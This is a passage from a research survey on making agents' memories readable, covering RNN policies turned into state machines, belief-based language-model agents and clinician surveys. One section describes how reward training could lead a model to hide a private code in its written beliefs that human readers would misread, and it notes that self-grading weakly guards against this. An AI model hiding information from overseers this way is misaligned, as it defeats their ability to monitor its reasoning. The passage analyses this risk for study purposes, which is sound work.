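| Game | RNN score | Score of the state machine | Nodes after merging | Distinct observations after merging |
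|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The large losses came from rare situations that the codes failed to capture. In Breakout, a player who clears the first board must press a button to continue. The state machine never presses it, so the game times out. A doctor would also least want a compressed memory to lose facts that are rare but critical.

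The small machine for Bowling does not distinguish between observations, so it plays a fixed sequence of moves. In the machine for Pong, the next node depends only on the current observation. Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy reacts to the screen and needs no memory.

### Is the smallest machine the clearest?

In a later paper, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) criticise the merging step. They point out that merging preserves the policy's behaviour but ignores meaning, so game situations that a person would consider unrelated can end up in one node. The smallest memory for the clinic that treats after any positive result in three tests happened to have states that are easy to name, but in Pong the researchers could not work out what the merged nodes stood for.

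They therefore start from the unmerged machine, which has hundreds or thousands of nodes, and simplify only the drawing. For example, a long chain of nodes without a branch becomes a single arrow labelled with its length. The remaining nodes are the decision points, where the next node depends on the observation.

For one Pong policy, this left a single decision point, which led to three loops of moves. The game images that led to different loops were almost identical. The researchers found that the ball's starting position differs very slightly between odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned to respond to the difference. They then deleted branches one at a time, measured the score, and found that a single fixed loop was enough to win 21–0.

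The same thing happened in all seven Atari games they tried. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and kept its score of 1,820. These versions of the games contain no randomness, so the screen shows how far a fixed script has run. The same play can therefore be described as a policy that depends only on the screen, as in the earlier analysis of Pong, or as a fixed script, as here. Models of the ADNI scans have a similar ambiguity, because a memory that seems to store information about the patient may only count visits.

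The deletions show that the policy can win without using the ball's position at that point, although the original policy did use it to choose its loop. Danesh and colleagues say that the shortened machine is a test of which observations matter, not an exact copy of the original.

The method also produced readable results for two simple control tasks with random starting positions. The policy for balancing a pole on a cart consisted mainly of two nodes, "push left" and "push right", with switches that depend on the pole's speed and angle. The policy for landing a spacecraft still had at least 184 decision points after the deletions, and the researchers could not describe it concisely. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs mostly passed through different nodes, so there was little common structure to draw.

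### Small controllers that a computer can check

Another advantage of a state machine over an RNN is that a computer can calculate its performance exactly. A controller with $|N|$ nodes, acting in a POMDP with $|S|$ states, forms a system with at most $|N| \times |S|$ combined states, so standard software can compute the probability that it ever reaches a bad state. An RNN's memory can take infinitely many values, so researchers generally have to rely on simulations.

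Chakraborty and colleagues use this to build a controller from a planner's choices. A learning algorithm queries the planner for its action after selected histories and builds a controller that fits the results. A model checker, a program that verifies such systems, then tests whether the controller is safe enough. If it isn't, the algorithm looks for a point in the failed runs where the controller's action differs from the planner's, and corrects the controller there. Poor choices by the planner don't undermine the guarantee, because acceptance depends only on the model checker's test.

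In their example, a robot sees only the colour of its cell. The controller tries to move right three times and then moves up and down between two safe cells forever. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, so the robot reaches the safe pair with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Three of the four nodes count attempts, which makes this memory easy to read.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues work with much larger problems in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They train an RNN by reinforcement learning, then train a second network to imitate it with a fixed number of memory nodes, which the user chooses. The table compares their three-node controllers with those from Saynt, a leading planner that had 30 minutes per problem. Higher values are better.

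| Problem | States | Observations | Saynt | RNN | Three-node controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Network (larger version) | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Reducing the RNN's memory to three nodes lowers performance only slightly here, and on the larger problems the resulting controller performs much better than the planner. The loss is larger when one controller has to work in many versions of a problem. With 7,056 versions of an avoidance task, the gap between the RNN and the controller widened as the RNN improved. A similar network not limited to a few nodes matched the RNN, so the limited memory caused the gap.

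Hudák and colleagues want controllers that a computer can verify, and these would be hard for a person to read. A controller with three nodes and 158,000 observations has a table of about 474,000 rows. It chooses actions and next nodes at random, with probabilities that the network computes for each row, so the same history can lead to different nodes. Decision trees that reproduce the tables exactly might not help much. They save space when many rows have the same output, but a neural network can give slightly different probabilities for every row. Someone would first have to round the probabilities and then check how much this reduces performance.

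### Rules about what the planner believes

Some planners, such as Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), choose actions without a written policy. POMCP stores its belief as a large sample of possible states. Before each action, it simulates many possible futures from that sample and picks the action with the best average result. The belief is its memory, and the states in it may have names, but there is no readable rule that links beliefs to actions.

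In *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020) let an expert write a rule with the numbers left blank, such as "drive fast if the probability that the path is clear is at least $x$". A solver then finds the value of $x$ that makes the rule match as many of the planner's recorded decisions as possible.

They tried this on the tiger problem, in which a player listens for a tiger before choosing one of two doors. One fitted rule was to listen while the confidence in either side is at most 0.847 and to open a door at 0.966 or more. The two numbers differ because the planner never had a belief between them. A lead of one report gives a confidence of 0.85, and a lead of two gives 0.97. The fitted rule therefore amounts to opening a door once one side leads by two reports, which is also the optimal rule when the game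 continues indefinitely.

The researchers deliberately gave this planner a wrong setting, which made nearly a quarter of its decisions wrong. The fitted rule was still sensible, partly because the expert's template required confidence above 0.9 to open a door, so decisions far from the rule were likely errors. When the researchers used the exact solution to determine which decisions were wrong, this test detected them with an AUROC of 0.995, against 0.675 for a standard anomaly detection method.

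In their larger example, a robot drives along a path of eight segments, each of which may be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. That makes 6,561 possible states. The expert's template refers only to the current segment, and the fitted rule is to drive fast if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The probability of "clear" is at least 0.910.
- The probability of "heavily obstructed" is at most 0.013.
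- The probability of "clear" is at least 0.838 and that of "lightly obstructed" is at least 0.132.

Of 3,500 decisions, 33 broke the rule. The table shows four occasions when the robot drove fast without meeting any of the conditions. Each decision's distance from the rule ranges from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted decisions beyond 0.1 as unexpected.

| Clear | Lightly obstructed | Heavily obstructed | Distance from the rule | Unexpected? |
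|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.353 | yes |
| 0.678 | 0.228 | 0.094 | 0.139 | yes |
| 0.775 | 0.196 | 0.029 | 0.041 | no |
| 0.826 | 0.160 | 0.014 | 0.011 | no |

In the first case, the robot drove fast with almost no information about the segment, which looks like a real fault. Only four of the 33 decisions were unexpected in this sense, and the others were close to the boundary, where a short rule is bound to be slightly wrong.

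An action is "unexpected" if the expert's template doesn't allow it. The planner's choice also depends on the rest of the path and the time elapsed, so an unexpected action could be right for reasons the template leaves out. This matters more in a follow-up, *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), which replaces anomalous actions with ones that satisfy the rule. The planner and rule together outperformed the planner alone when the planner had a wrong setting, but overriding a correct planner with a crude rule could make decisions worse.

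### Starting from the user's own rules

Another option is to let the user's rules define the policy, so that nothing has to be explained afterwards. Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability*, give the example of a robot on a spaceship that has lost contact with the ship. Either of them may be broken, and the user would rather risk repairing the robot:

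- If the probability that the robot is broken exceeds $\theta_1$, repair the robot.
- Otherwise, if the probability that the ship is broken exceeds $\theta_2$, repair the ship.
- Otherwise, wait.

The user knows the order of the rules but not what should count as a high probability, so the computer chooses $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to reach the goal as quickly as possible. Bramblett and Srivastava prove that the infinitely many possible thresholds produce only finitely many different behaviours within a fixed number of steps, which makes the search easier.

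The tiger problem shows why. If the player listens at most ten times, one side's lead over the other is a whole number between −10 and 10, so the belief can take only 21 values. Moving a threshold changes the policy only when it passes one of these values, so all thresholds between 0.85 and 0.97, for example, give the same policy. The average cost is therefore constant within each region of thresholds and can jump at the borders.

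The best region can still be hard to find, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and good ones may lie far apart. In a 12-step version of the spaceship problem, one good region has $\theta_1$ below 0.16 and another has $\theta_1$ above 0.83. Bramblett and Srivastava's algorithm tries a set of thresholds in simulation, works out which other thresholds would have allowed the same run, and divides the space accordingly. It then concentrates on the regions that look best.

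On three of four test problems, the resulting policies reached the goal more than 95% of the time. On the spaceship problem they reached it 72% of the time, but in a quarter of the cases nothing was broken and the goal was impossible. On two of the problems, optimising the thresholds raised the rate of reaching the goal by 60% over random thresholds with the same rules. This shows that the thresholds matter, but measuring how much the user's rules reduce performance would require a comparison with a planner that is free to ignore those rules.

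Such a rule reduces a belief over thousands of states to one or two probabilities that the user has named. Like Interpole's boundaries, it doesn't show how the history led to those probabilities.

### Can a neural memory simply be read?

If an RNN's memory already contained a belief about named states, researchers might be able to translate it without changing the network. Some evidence suggests that networks learn something like beliefs without being explicitly trained to.

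Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained RNNs by reinforcement learning on mazes and on hiking tasks with uncertain positions. They knew the true model of each task, so they could calculate the correct belief, or approximate it closely, after every history. They then estimated the mutual information between the network's memory $m$ and the belief $b$,

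$$I(m; b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(m, b)}{p(m)\, p(b)}\right],$$

which is zero if knowing one is no help in predicting the other. The mutual information rose during training, and networks that reached higher values also earned more reward. For parts of the state that didn't matter to the task, it fell. The networks thus seem to keep the relevant part of the belief and drop the rest, much as the theory of minimal memory would recommend.

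*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studies a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The network was trained only to predict the next symbol from a process with three hidden states, without any information about those states. The correct beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The same pattern appeared in a linear projection of the residual stream, the vector that the network builds up at each position in a sequence. Each coordinate of the projection was a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector.

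A translation like this is called a probe, a second model trained to predict something meaningful from a network's internal numbers. A linear probe that works well is good evidence that the network holds the information in a simple form. A more powerful probe is weaker evidence, because it might compute the information itself. For example, if a memory stored only the last ten observations, a large enough probe could learn to apply Bayes' rule to them and output a belief that the network had never computed.

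Even when a linear probe finds a quantity in a policy's memory, the policy may not use it. For example, a network that copied the three-test clinic would only need to store the time since the last positive result. The probability of illness falls with each negative test, so a probe could predict it fairly well from that memory. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that the network treats patients because they are likely to be ill, when in the simulated clinic it would treat some patients whose probability of illness was 0.01%.

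Lambrechts and colleagues found that relevant information grew while irrelevant information faded, which is stronger evidence than a single successful probe but still correlational. A direct test would change the memory so that the decoded belief moves from, say, 20% to 80%, then check whether the action changes as it would after real evidence. The weakness of this test is that the network may never produce the altered memory in normal use. Danesh and colleagues mention a similar criticism of methods that explain game-playing networks by altering their input images.

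Probing also requires known beliefs to compare the memory with. Both studies used artificial processes, for which researchers could calculate the correct beliefs. For patients, nobody knows the true probabilities that the disease will change or that a test is wrong, which this calculation requires. And a network that imitates a biased doctor might encode the doctor's mistaken beliefs, which a probe trained on correct ones could miss.

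## Can an agent keep its memory in plain language?

A large language model can act as an agent if a program gives it a task, carries out each action it proposes, and shows it the result before the next step. The task might be finding a mug in a simulated house or writing software. Each result reveals only part of the situation, so the agent needs a memory. By default, this memory is the full history, which the model rereads before every action. A person can read the history too, but it grows with every step and doesn't show which parts influenced a decision.

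The model can instead write a short summary of past observations and base its decisions on that. Matsson and colleagues chose the variables for arthritis beforehand, which this approach doesn't require. The memory also consists of words, unlike an RNN's, which is a vector.

### One call to remember, another to act

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, split each step into two calls to the same language model:

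1. The model receives the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the result. It writes a new belief.
2. The model receives the instructions and the new belief, but not the history. It chooses an action.

With $I$ for the instructions and $\pi$ for the language model, this is

$$m_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, m_t, a_t, z_t), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, m_{t+1}).$$

The "belief" here is text that need not contain probabilities. The model revises it using its general knowledge, not Bayes' rule. The model is instructed to include all important new information and not to mention future actions. It may reason at length before writing the belief, but the program passes on only the belief.

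One of their examples is a game of Wordle, in which the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word, here GUARD. The STARE row below comes from that game. The first guess is inferred from the belief that followed it, and the last two rows are invented to continue the game.

| Guess | Feedback | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CRONY | R is in the word but not second; C, O, N and Y are absent | No C, O, N or Y. R is first, third, fourth or fifth. |
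| STARE | A is third and R is fourth; S, T and E are absent | No C, O, N, Y, S, T or E. A is third and R is fourth. |
| DWARF | A and R are in place; D is in the word but not first; W and F are absent | As before, and no W or F. D is second or fifth. |
| GUARD | all correct | – |

After the second guess, the model no longer has access to the words CRONY and STARE, but it doesn't need them because the belief contains everything they revealed. At least six common words still fit (ALARM, AWARD, DWARF, GUARD, QUARK and WHARF), and the model has to work these out in the second call. Guessing DWARF leaves only GUARD.

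### What the models forgot or made up

Lidayan and colleagues first tested the method on three large models without extra training. The five tasks were Wordle, Mastermind (a number-guessing game), two games of identifying a thing or a city by asking questions, and diagnosing a customer's technical problem. Success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the same model reading the full history. In the tasks with large losses, models that wrote beliefs but also kept the history generally did better, so most of the loss came from withholding the history.

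The written beliefs show what went wrong. Sometimes a model drew a false conclusion from the latest result, such as that a code could not contain the same digit twice. Sometimes it wrote down something that had never happened. In one game of Mastermind, where feedback gives only the number of correct digits in the right and wrong places, the secret code was 4518. R1's belief correctly allowed for 12 codes. It then guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and the other digit was not in the code. Three of the 12 codes fit this result: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1's new belief cited feedback on an earlier guess that it had never made, and kept only 4527 and 4537. This ruled out the secret code, and later beliefs built on the mistake.

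A contradictory result can expose such an error, but by then the agent has wasted turns. With the full history, the model could have checked whether the guess ever happened. However, anyone who knows the rules can find the exact step where this memory went wrong, which is rarely possible with an RNN.

By step 20, the beliefs averaged 21% of the history's length for V3, 27% for R1 and 52% for Gemini. Gemini's were longer because it copied out the answers to all its questions. In the two question games, its beliefs were longer than the full history.

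Making two calls per step does not always double the number of reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On tasks where the belief worked about as well as the full history, Gemini used 48% more reasoning tokens per step with the belief than with the history, but R1 used 24% fewer, because when R1 was given the history it usually began by working out a belief anyway.

### Rewarding an accurate memory

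Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write better beliefs, but a reward for success at the end of a game penalises correct beliefs when the model loses and rewards wrong ones when it wins by luck. Lidayan and colleagues therefore add belief grading. At each step of a training game, the model writes a second belief from the same information, a grader scores both, and training makes the model more likely to write the better one. Grading stops for the rest of the game after a sufficiently bad belief, since later beliefs would inherit its errors.

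They tested this on small models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. In Combination Lock, a three-character version of Wordle, a program can compute from the history which characters remain possible in each position. A separate language model translates the written belief into the same form, and the belief scores 1 if it matches the program's result exactly and 0 otherwise.

Early in training, the model could learn that neither 1 nor 2 was in the lock and then write that the first digit was 1 or 2. Late in training, it correctly deduced that a digit in the lock that was neither first nor third must be second. In tests with unfamiliar characters, the model with graded beliefs made 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 without grading and 9.7 for a model trained with the full history.

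Most tasks have no program that can compute the right belief. In a programming task, the agent asks a simulated user up to ten questions and then writes a function, which must pass ten hidden tests. Here the grade measures how well the model can predict the user's last answer from the new belief:

$$\text{grade} = \log \pi(z_t \mid I, m_t, a_t, m_{t+1}).$$

If the belief omits what the user said, the answer is hard to predict and the grade is low.

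| Memory | Tests passed | Tasks solved | Peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51.9% | 39.3% | 1,408 |
| Written belief | 45.5% | 31.4% | 420 |
| Written belief with grading | 47.9% | 35.6% | 601 |

Lidayan and colleagues summarise this as a cut in the performance gap from 21% to 8%. Their detailed results show smaller improvements, from 12% to 8% for tests passed and from 20% to 9% for tasks solved, so the summary seems to mix the two measures. Grading did halve the number of training steps.

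The other remedy is to penalise length. An earlier system, MEM1, carries its entire reasoning forward as memory, so penalising the memory's length would also discourage reasoning. ABBEL stores the belief separately from its reasoning, so it can penalise the belief alone. The penalty applies only to the part of the longest belief in each run that exceeds 400 tokens.

The two systems trained on two search questions at a time and were then tested on 16 at once. ABBEL with the penalty got 3.45 answers right on average, using at most 729 tokens, while MEM1 got 2.47 right with 1,086. ABBEL therefore got 40% more answers right with a third less memory. A model with the full history did about as well as ABBEL (3.63) but needed 9,613 tokens. All three scores are low for 16 questions, so the results are better evidence that ABBEL saves memory than that it can solve the task.

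### Copied results

An agent that rewrites its summary at every step can introduce errors each time. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids rewriting. Its memory contains the task, a short description of the current sub-goal (such as locating an object), the actions already tried for that sub-goal, the actions now available, and a few earlier results. In a single call at each step, the model decides whether to save the latest result, writes the sub-goal and chooses an action. The saved results are copies, so the model cannot distort them, but it can fail to save one that it later needs.

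The system completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same set of examples. But better training data may explain much of this gain. Jiang and colleagues separated the two effects on ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, using a smaller model:

| Training examples | Memory | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original actions | full history | 48.5% |
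| Only actions that advance the task | full history | 80.5% |
| Unhelpful actions replaced by helpful ones | full history | 84.5% |
| Unhelpful actions replaced by helpful ones | PABU | 90.0% |

The changes to the examples account for 36 of the 41.5 percentage points, and the memory for the other 5.5. The memory also halved the text the model had to read.

### Conclusions with scores

A false memory can protect itself. Suppose an online service times out a few times and the agent notes that it is broken. The agent then stops using the service and never finds out that it was only busy. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, store the rival explanations side by side, each with a score, and carry them from one session to the next. When new evidence supports a conclusion, its score rises from $p$ to

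$$\min\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-e),\; 0.99\bigr),$$

where $e$ is the language model's own estimate of how strong the evidence is, between 0 and 1. With $p$ and $e$ both at 0.7, the score becomes 0.91, and another observation of the same strength raises it to 0.97. Evidence for a competing conclusion resets the score to 0.25, however high it was.

A score of 0.97 does not mean that an explanation has a 97% chance of being true. The scores of rival explanations need not add up to 1, and the paper's appendix describes them as "not calibrated probabilities". The formula also treats every timeout as independent evidence, even if a single outage caused them all.

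The scores still seem to help. With GPT-4o-mini, the system averaged 42.4 on a 100-point measure of answers about long conversations, compared with 41.0 for the best competitor. It solved about 60% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 54%. After the researchers planted false memories, it corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored only one conclusion at a time.

### Computed probabilities

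If the transition and observation probabilities are known, an ordinary program can compute the belief state. Chattopadhayay and Halder do this outside the language model and give the model only a list of the possible states with their probabilities, not the history. On the tiger problem, GPT-4o found the safe door in 38 of 40 games with the computed belief, 32 with a belief it wrote itself, and 32 with no belief. Without the computed belief, it opened a door after a single sound in every game, so writing its own belief did not make it listen longer before choosing.

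The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the system with the computed belief won only 21 of 25 games in another set. In a second task, with 64 possible states of a computer network, the written belief had the best average score, but the results varied too much to rank the methods. An agent in an unfamiliar house, or one that advises on a real patient, would lack the probabilities needed to compute the belief.

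### Facts in a graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as short triples, such as (mug, in, cabinet). *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) turns each result into triples, deletes outdated ones, and gives the language model only those relevant to the task. A separate call uses the same facts to check whether the proposed action serves the goal. If this check rejects several actions in a row, the agent simulates possible futures before it acts. Xu and Fekri report significant advantages over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

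Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability*, also record when the agent learned each fact and how often it has used it. Their agent moves through a grid of rooms and must say where people and objects are, without the help of a language model. At step 12, its memory might contain:

| Fact | Step added | Last used | Times recalled |
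|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah is in the living room | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Sarah is in the kitchen | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The floor lamp is in the attic | 2 | 9 | 3 |

When asked "Where is Sarah?", the agent answers "the kitchen" if its rule is "use the newest fact" and "the living room" if its rule is "use the most often recalled fact". If the memory is full, the rule "delete the least recalled fact" removes the more recent sighting of Sarah, in the kitchen, while "delete the oldest fact" removes the fact about the lamp.

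A neural network chooses one of three such rules for answering, one of three for exploring and one of three for deleting. When the memory had room for 512 facts, the best version of this system outperformed the alternatives in held-out tests. A reader can trace every answer to a named rule and a dated fact, but can't see why the network chose that rule. Contextualized Policy Recovery has the same limitation, because an opaque network generates its readable coefficients.

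### Giving up words

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, argue that text is a poor medium for uncertainty, because each rewriting can lose evidence or settle too early on one explanation. Their memory has one vector for evidence that all explanations share and eight more for rival hypotheses, each with a weight. After every action, the system compares how well the hypotheses predicted the result:

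$$\epsilon_i = \ell_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \ell_j,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of the probability that hypothesis $i$ gave to what happened. A positive $\epsilon_i$ means that the hypothesis predicted better than average. The system revises the vectors with the help of these scores and then recalculates the weights. The language model receives the memory as 12 vectors placed in front of its text.

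Keeping separate hypotheses preserves the connections between facts. Suppose a mug is either in the cabinet or in the sink, with equal probability. Two hypotheses, each with a weight of 0.5, represent this exactly. A memory that stored "cabinet, 50%" and "sink, 50%" as independent facts would imply a 25% chance that the mug is in both places. A sentence such as "it is in one or the other" also avoids this error, so separate hypotheses should have an advantage over text mainly when many uncertain facts interact.

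The table compares LAMB with PABU and with a commercial model that received the full history but was not trained on the tasks. The first two columns show the percentage of tasks solved, and the last two show average progress.

| System | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
| PABU | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |

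LAMB also took less than half as long as PABU per ALFWorld task, since it doesn't have to write its memory out.

One test compared what LAMB's and PABU's memories retained. After the agent visited a place and took eight unrelated steps, the researchers checked whether its memory was enough to identify, from four options, what the agent had seen there. LAMB's vectors always gave the right answer. PABU's text, read by a language model, gave the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. PABU is designed to drop details that seem unnecessary, so this result alone doesn't show that its memory is inadequate. But PABU's memory was also no better than chance at showing whether the object the agent needed had been there. In ALFWorld, a fifth of PABU's actions repeated a failed attempt without fixing the cause, while none of LAMB's did.

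These results are weaker evidence against keeping memory in text than they appear. A version of LAMB whose language model received no memory still solved 80% of ALFWorld tasks, so most of these tasks hardly require memory. A version with 12 vectors but without the division into shared evidence and hypotheses solved only 46.5%, so vectors are not automatically better than text. LAMB's training also used the simulator's true state. Without it, LAMB scored 86.5% on ALFWorld, the same as PABU. The memory of Liao and colleagues scored 6% in this comparison, a tenth of its original result. The comparison used a smaller model and a stricter limit on actions, but a gap that large suggests that the set-up did not suit the method.

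Ding and colleagues illustrate the memory with sentences such as "The lamp is on dresser 1", but the agent itself uses only vectors. Part of the system learns to predict named facts from these vectors, and a developer could print the predictions, which an ordinary RNN doesn't provide. However, the vectors may also hold information that the predictions leave out. Lanier and colleagues avoided this problem in the fully named version of their method by giving the action network only the named estimates. Text is also easier to correct, because an operator can delete a false sentence, while there is no obvious way to remove one false fact from a vector.

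### Is the text the only route from past to action?

A written memory can explain how the past affected a decision only if the past could not have affected that decision in any other way. ABBEL meets this condition because the call that chooses the action never receives the history.

A belief written in plain language is not a reliable account of what an agent's decisions depend on if the agent can also read the full history. When Lidayan and colleagues gave R1 both, it tended to ignore the belief and work everything out again from the history. An auditor who read only the belief would have seen something the model barely used. The same doubt applies to any agent that summarizes its situation but can still read the complete log.

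A single route also makes the memory easy to test. Someone can change one sentence, repeat the second call and see whether the action changes. The edited sentence is still ordinary input, unlike an altered RNN vector. Lidayan and colleagues mainly measured success and memory use, and did not examine in detail how graded beliefs affect which action is chosen.

Even then, only the memory is readable. A language model with billions of weights still turns it into an action, which can be hard to predict. In the network task, Chattopadhayay and Halder compared 24 pairs of histories that justify exactly the same belief. When GPT-4o wrote its own beliefs, its choices within a typical pair were nearly the same, but in about a quarter of the pairs they had nothing in common. Its choices were more consistent with the computed belief. Some of the written beliefs may have differed in content and others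 only in wording, but the test does not distinguish these cases.

### Can training change what the words mean?

Rewarding a model for success does not require it to use words with their ordinary meanings. For example, it could learn to write "probably" when an object is in a drawer and "perhaps" when it is on a shelf. The call that chooses the action could learn to use this signal, while a human reader would see only an expression of doubt. Because the same model writes and reads the beliefs, it could learn to write and read such a code at the same time.

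The two kinds of belief grading differ in how well they guard against this. In Combination Lock, a separate model has to translate the belief, so a private code would get a bad grade. In the programming task, the model being trained grades its own beliefs, so a code that it could decode might score well. This grade is also higher for beliefs that the model would be likely to write after the user's answer, which should encourage normal wording, but training gradually changes what the model is likely to write. The length penalty adds some pressure to abbreviate, though only above 400 tokens.

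Lidayan and colleagues conclude from their own inspection that the beliefs remain interpretable after training, and the examples they print are in ordinary English. They trained for only 100 to 260 steps, so this is weak evidence about much longer training. A stronger test would give the beliefs to a person or an unrelated model and ask for the next action. If that person or model did as well as the trained model, the words would probably still mean what they appear to mean.

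### A fluent summary can be wrong

In one game of Twenty Questions, the answer was "waistcoat". After 15 questions, R1's belief described a strapless bridal top, labelled "confirmed". Gemini's belief listed 15 numbered statements about a short-sleeved shirt to wear with a tuxedo. Both beliefs were wrong, though detailed and well organised. Another language model answered the questions, so some errors may have come from its answers. The beliefs alone do not show whether a model distorted a correct answer or accurately recorded a false one.

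An example Lidayan and colleagues use to show how concise the beliefs become has a similar flaw. The task asks whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue. The belief reads like a settled answer, but it states that the building at 110 West 7th Street is taller, which is neither of the two addresses in the question.

Catching such errors requires comparing the belief with the history. The program can store the history even if the model never sees it, and each comparison involves only the old belief, one action, one result and the new belief. A computer can check the beliefs in Combination Lock, but a medical summary would need an expert. Copied results and dated facts are easier to verify than free text because a checker can look each one up in the history.

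Omissions are harder to notice. A summary that leaves out a patient's severe reaction to a drug looks just like the summary of a patient who never had one.

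## Do domain experts understand these models?

Researchers who call a model readable are usually relying on their own judgment. In two studies, researchers also asked clinicians, who preferred readable memories to raw records and to an RNN's numbers. But the surveys measured what the clinicians liked and how well they felt they understood. Experiments on other systems suggest that neither reliably predicts what a person can do with a model.

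### Nine clinicians and a triangle

Hüyük and colleagues surveyed nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. Each saw a short presentation on the scan task, reward functions and the triangle of beliefs, and then answered two multiple-choice questions. None knew which method the researchers had developed.

One question showed a patient's history in three forms: the latest visit alone, the full record, and the path through the triangle that Interpole had fitted. All nine chose the path. The other question showed a policy for ordering scans, either as a reward function or as regions of the triangle, and seven chose the regions. If all nine had guessed at random, the chance of everyone picking the path would be about 1 in 20,000. The chance of seven or more picking the regions would be 9%, so that result is weaker evidence.

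The wording of the questions matters more than the numbers, because each question stated a claim and asked which picture expressed it most readily. In the question about histories, the claim was that an MRI had made the patient's impairment apparent. The clinician who disputed this claim still chose the triangle as the best illustration of what they called a "(false) hypothesis". They cited the patient's worsening dementia rating, which appears in the record but not in the triangle. The preferred picture therefore made a doubtful claim look clear, and a reader needed the less popular format to challenge it.

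The comments also suggest that some clinicians chose a format rather than a model. One always prefers pictures to tables, and another wrote that any diagram is better than none. Several who chose the triangle had trouble reading it. They asked how the researchers calculated the dots, what the scale on the sides meant, and whether a boundary had to run parallel to a side (it doesn't). One pointed out that the clearest picture conveyed the least data, and that the triangle joins normal functioning directly to dementia, as if patients could skip the stage in between.

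### The highest score went to a model without memory

Pace and colleagues asked five practising UK clinicians to score four models out of ten for how well they could understand the decision-making process. These clinicians also did not know who had developed each method. The table shows their average scores beside each model's accuracy on the scan task.

| Model | Understandability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
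| Decision tree without memory | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| Poetree | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| Interpole | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| RNN | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The model rated easiest to understand ignores past observations and predicts scans little better than guessing. Pace and colleagues fairly call it overly simplistic, but its rating shows that the question measures how easy a model is to understand, regardless of how well it predicts. A rule of never ordering a scan would be even easier to understand, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Understandability scores therefore mean little unless the models being compared account for the decisions about equally well.

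The clinicians also scored Poetree's simplified drawing, whose AUROC is 0.59, not the full tree in the table.

The RNN's score of 0.3 is unsurprising. According to the appendix, the survey illustrated the RNN with a table of eight memory numbers for each visit, such as +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.0. Pace and colleagues had also calculated how much each input contributed to the RNN's predictions. Showing clinicians those contributions would have made a fairer comparison, since nobody proposes that doctors read the raw memory numbers.

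The clinicians' comments are more informative than their scores. They said the tree's flow chart was closest to how they work, which is to eliminate possible diagnoses step by step. They found it unclear how Interpole gets from a test result to a point in the triangle. They also found Poetree's memory hard to interpret, particularly in versions where each leaf computes the next memory from the previous one. Pace and colleagues suggest displaying that memory as a position in a triangle of diagnoses, which would bring back some of the problems clinicians had with Interpole.

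Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable result would need more participants. One of the five physicians also helped turn a clinical guideline into a tree for the project, and so may have been more familiar with trees. All four average scores end in .3, which is impossible with five whole-number scores, so either some clinicians gave fractions of a point or not all of them scored every model.

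Both surveys came from the same research group, and in each the group's newest method did better than every other method that uses past observations. This doesn't invalidate the answers, which are useful because doctors are unlikely to use a model they dislike and their complaints about the triangle can help anyone who wants to redraw it. But no clinician had to predict what a model would do, find a mistake in it or make a decision with its help.

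### A robot that explains its beliefs

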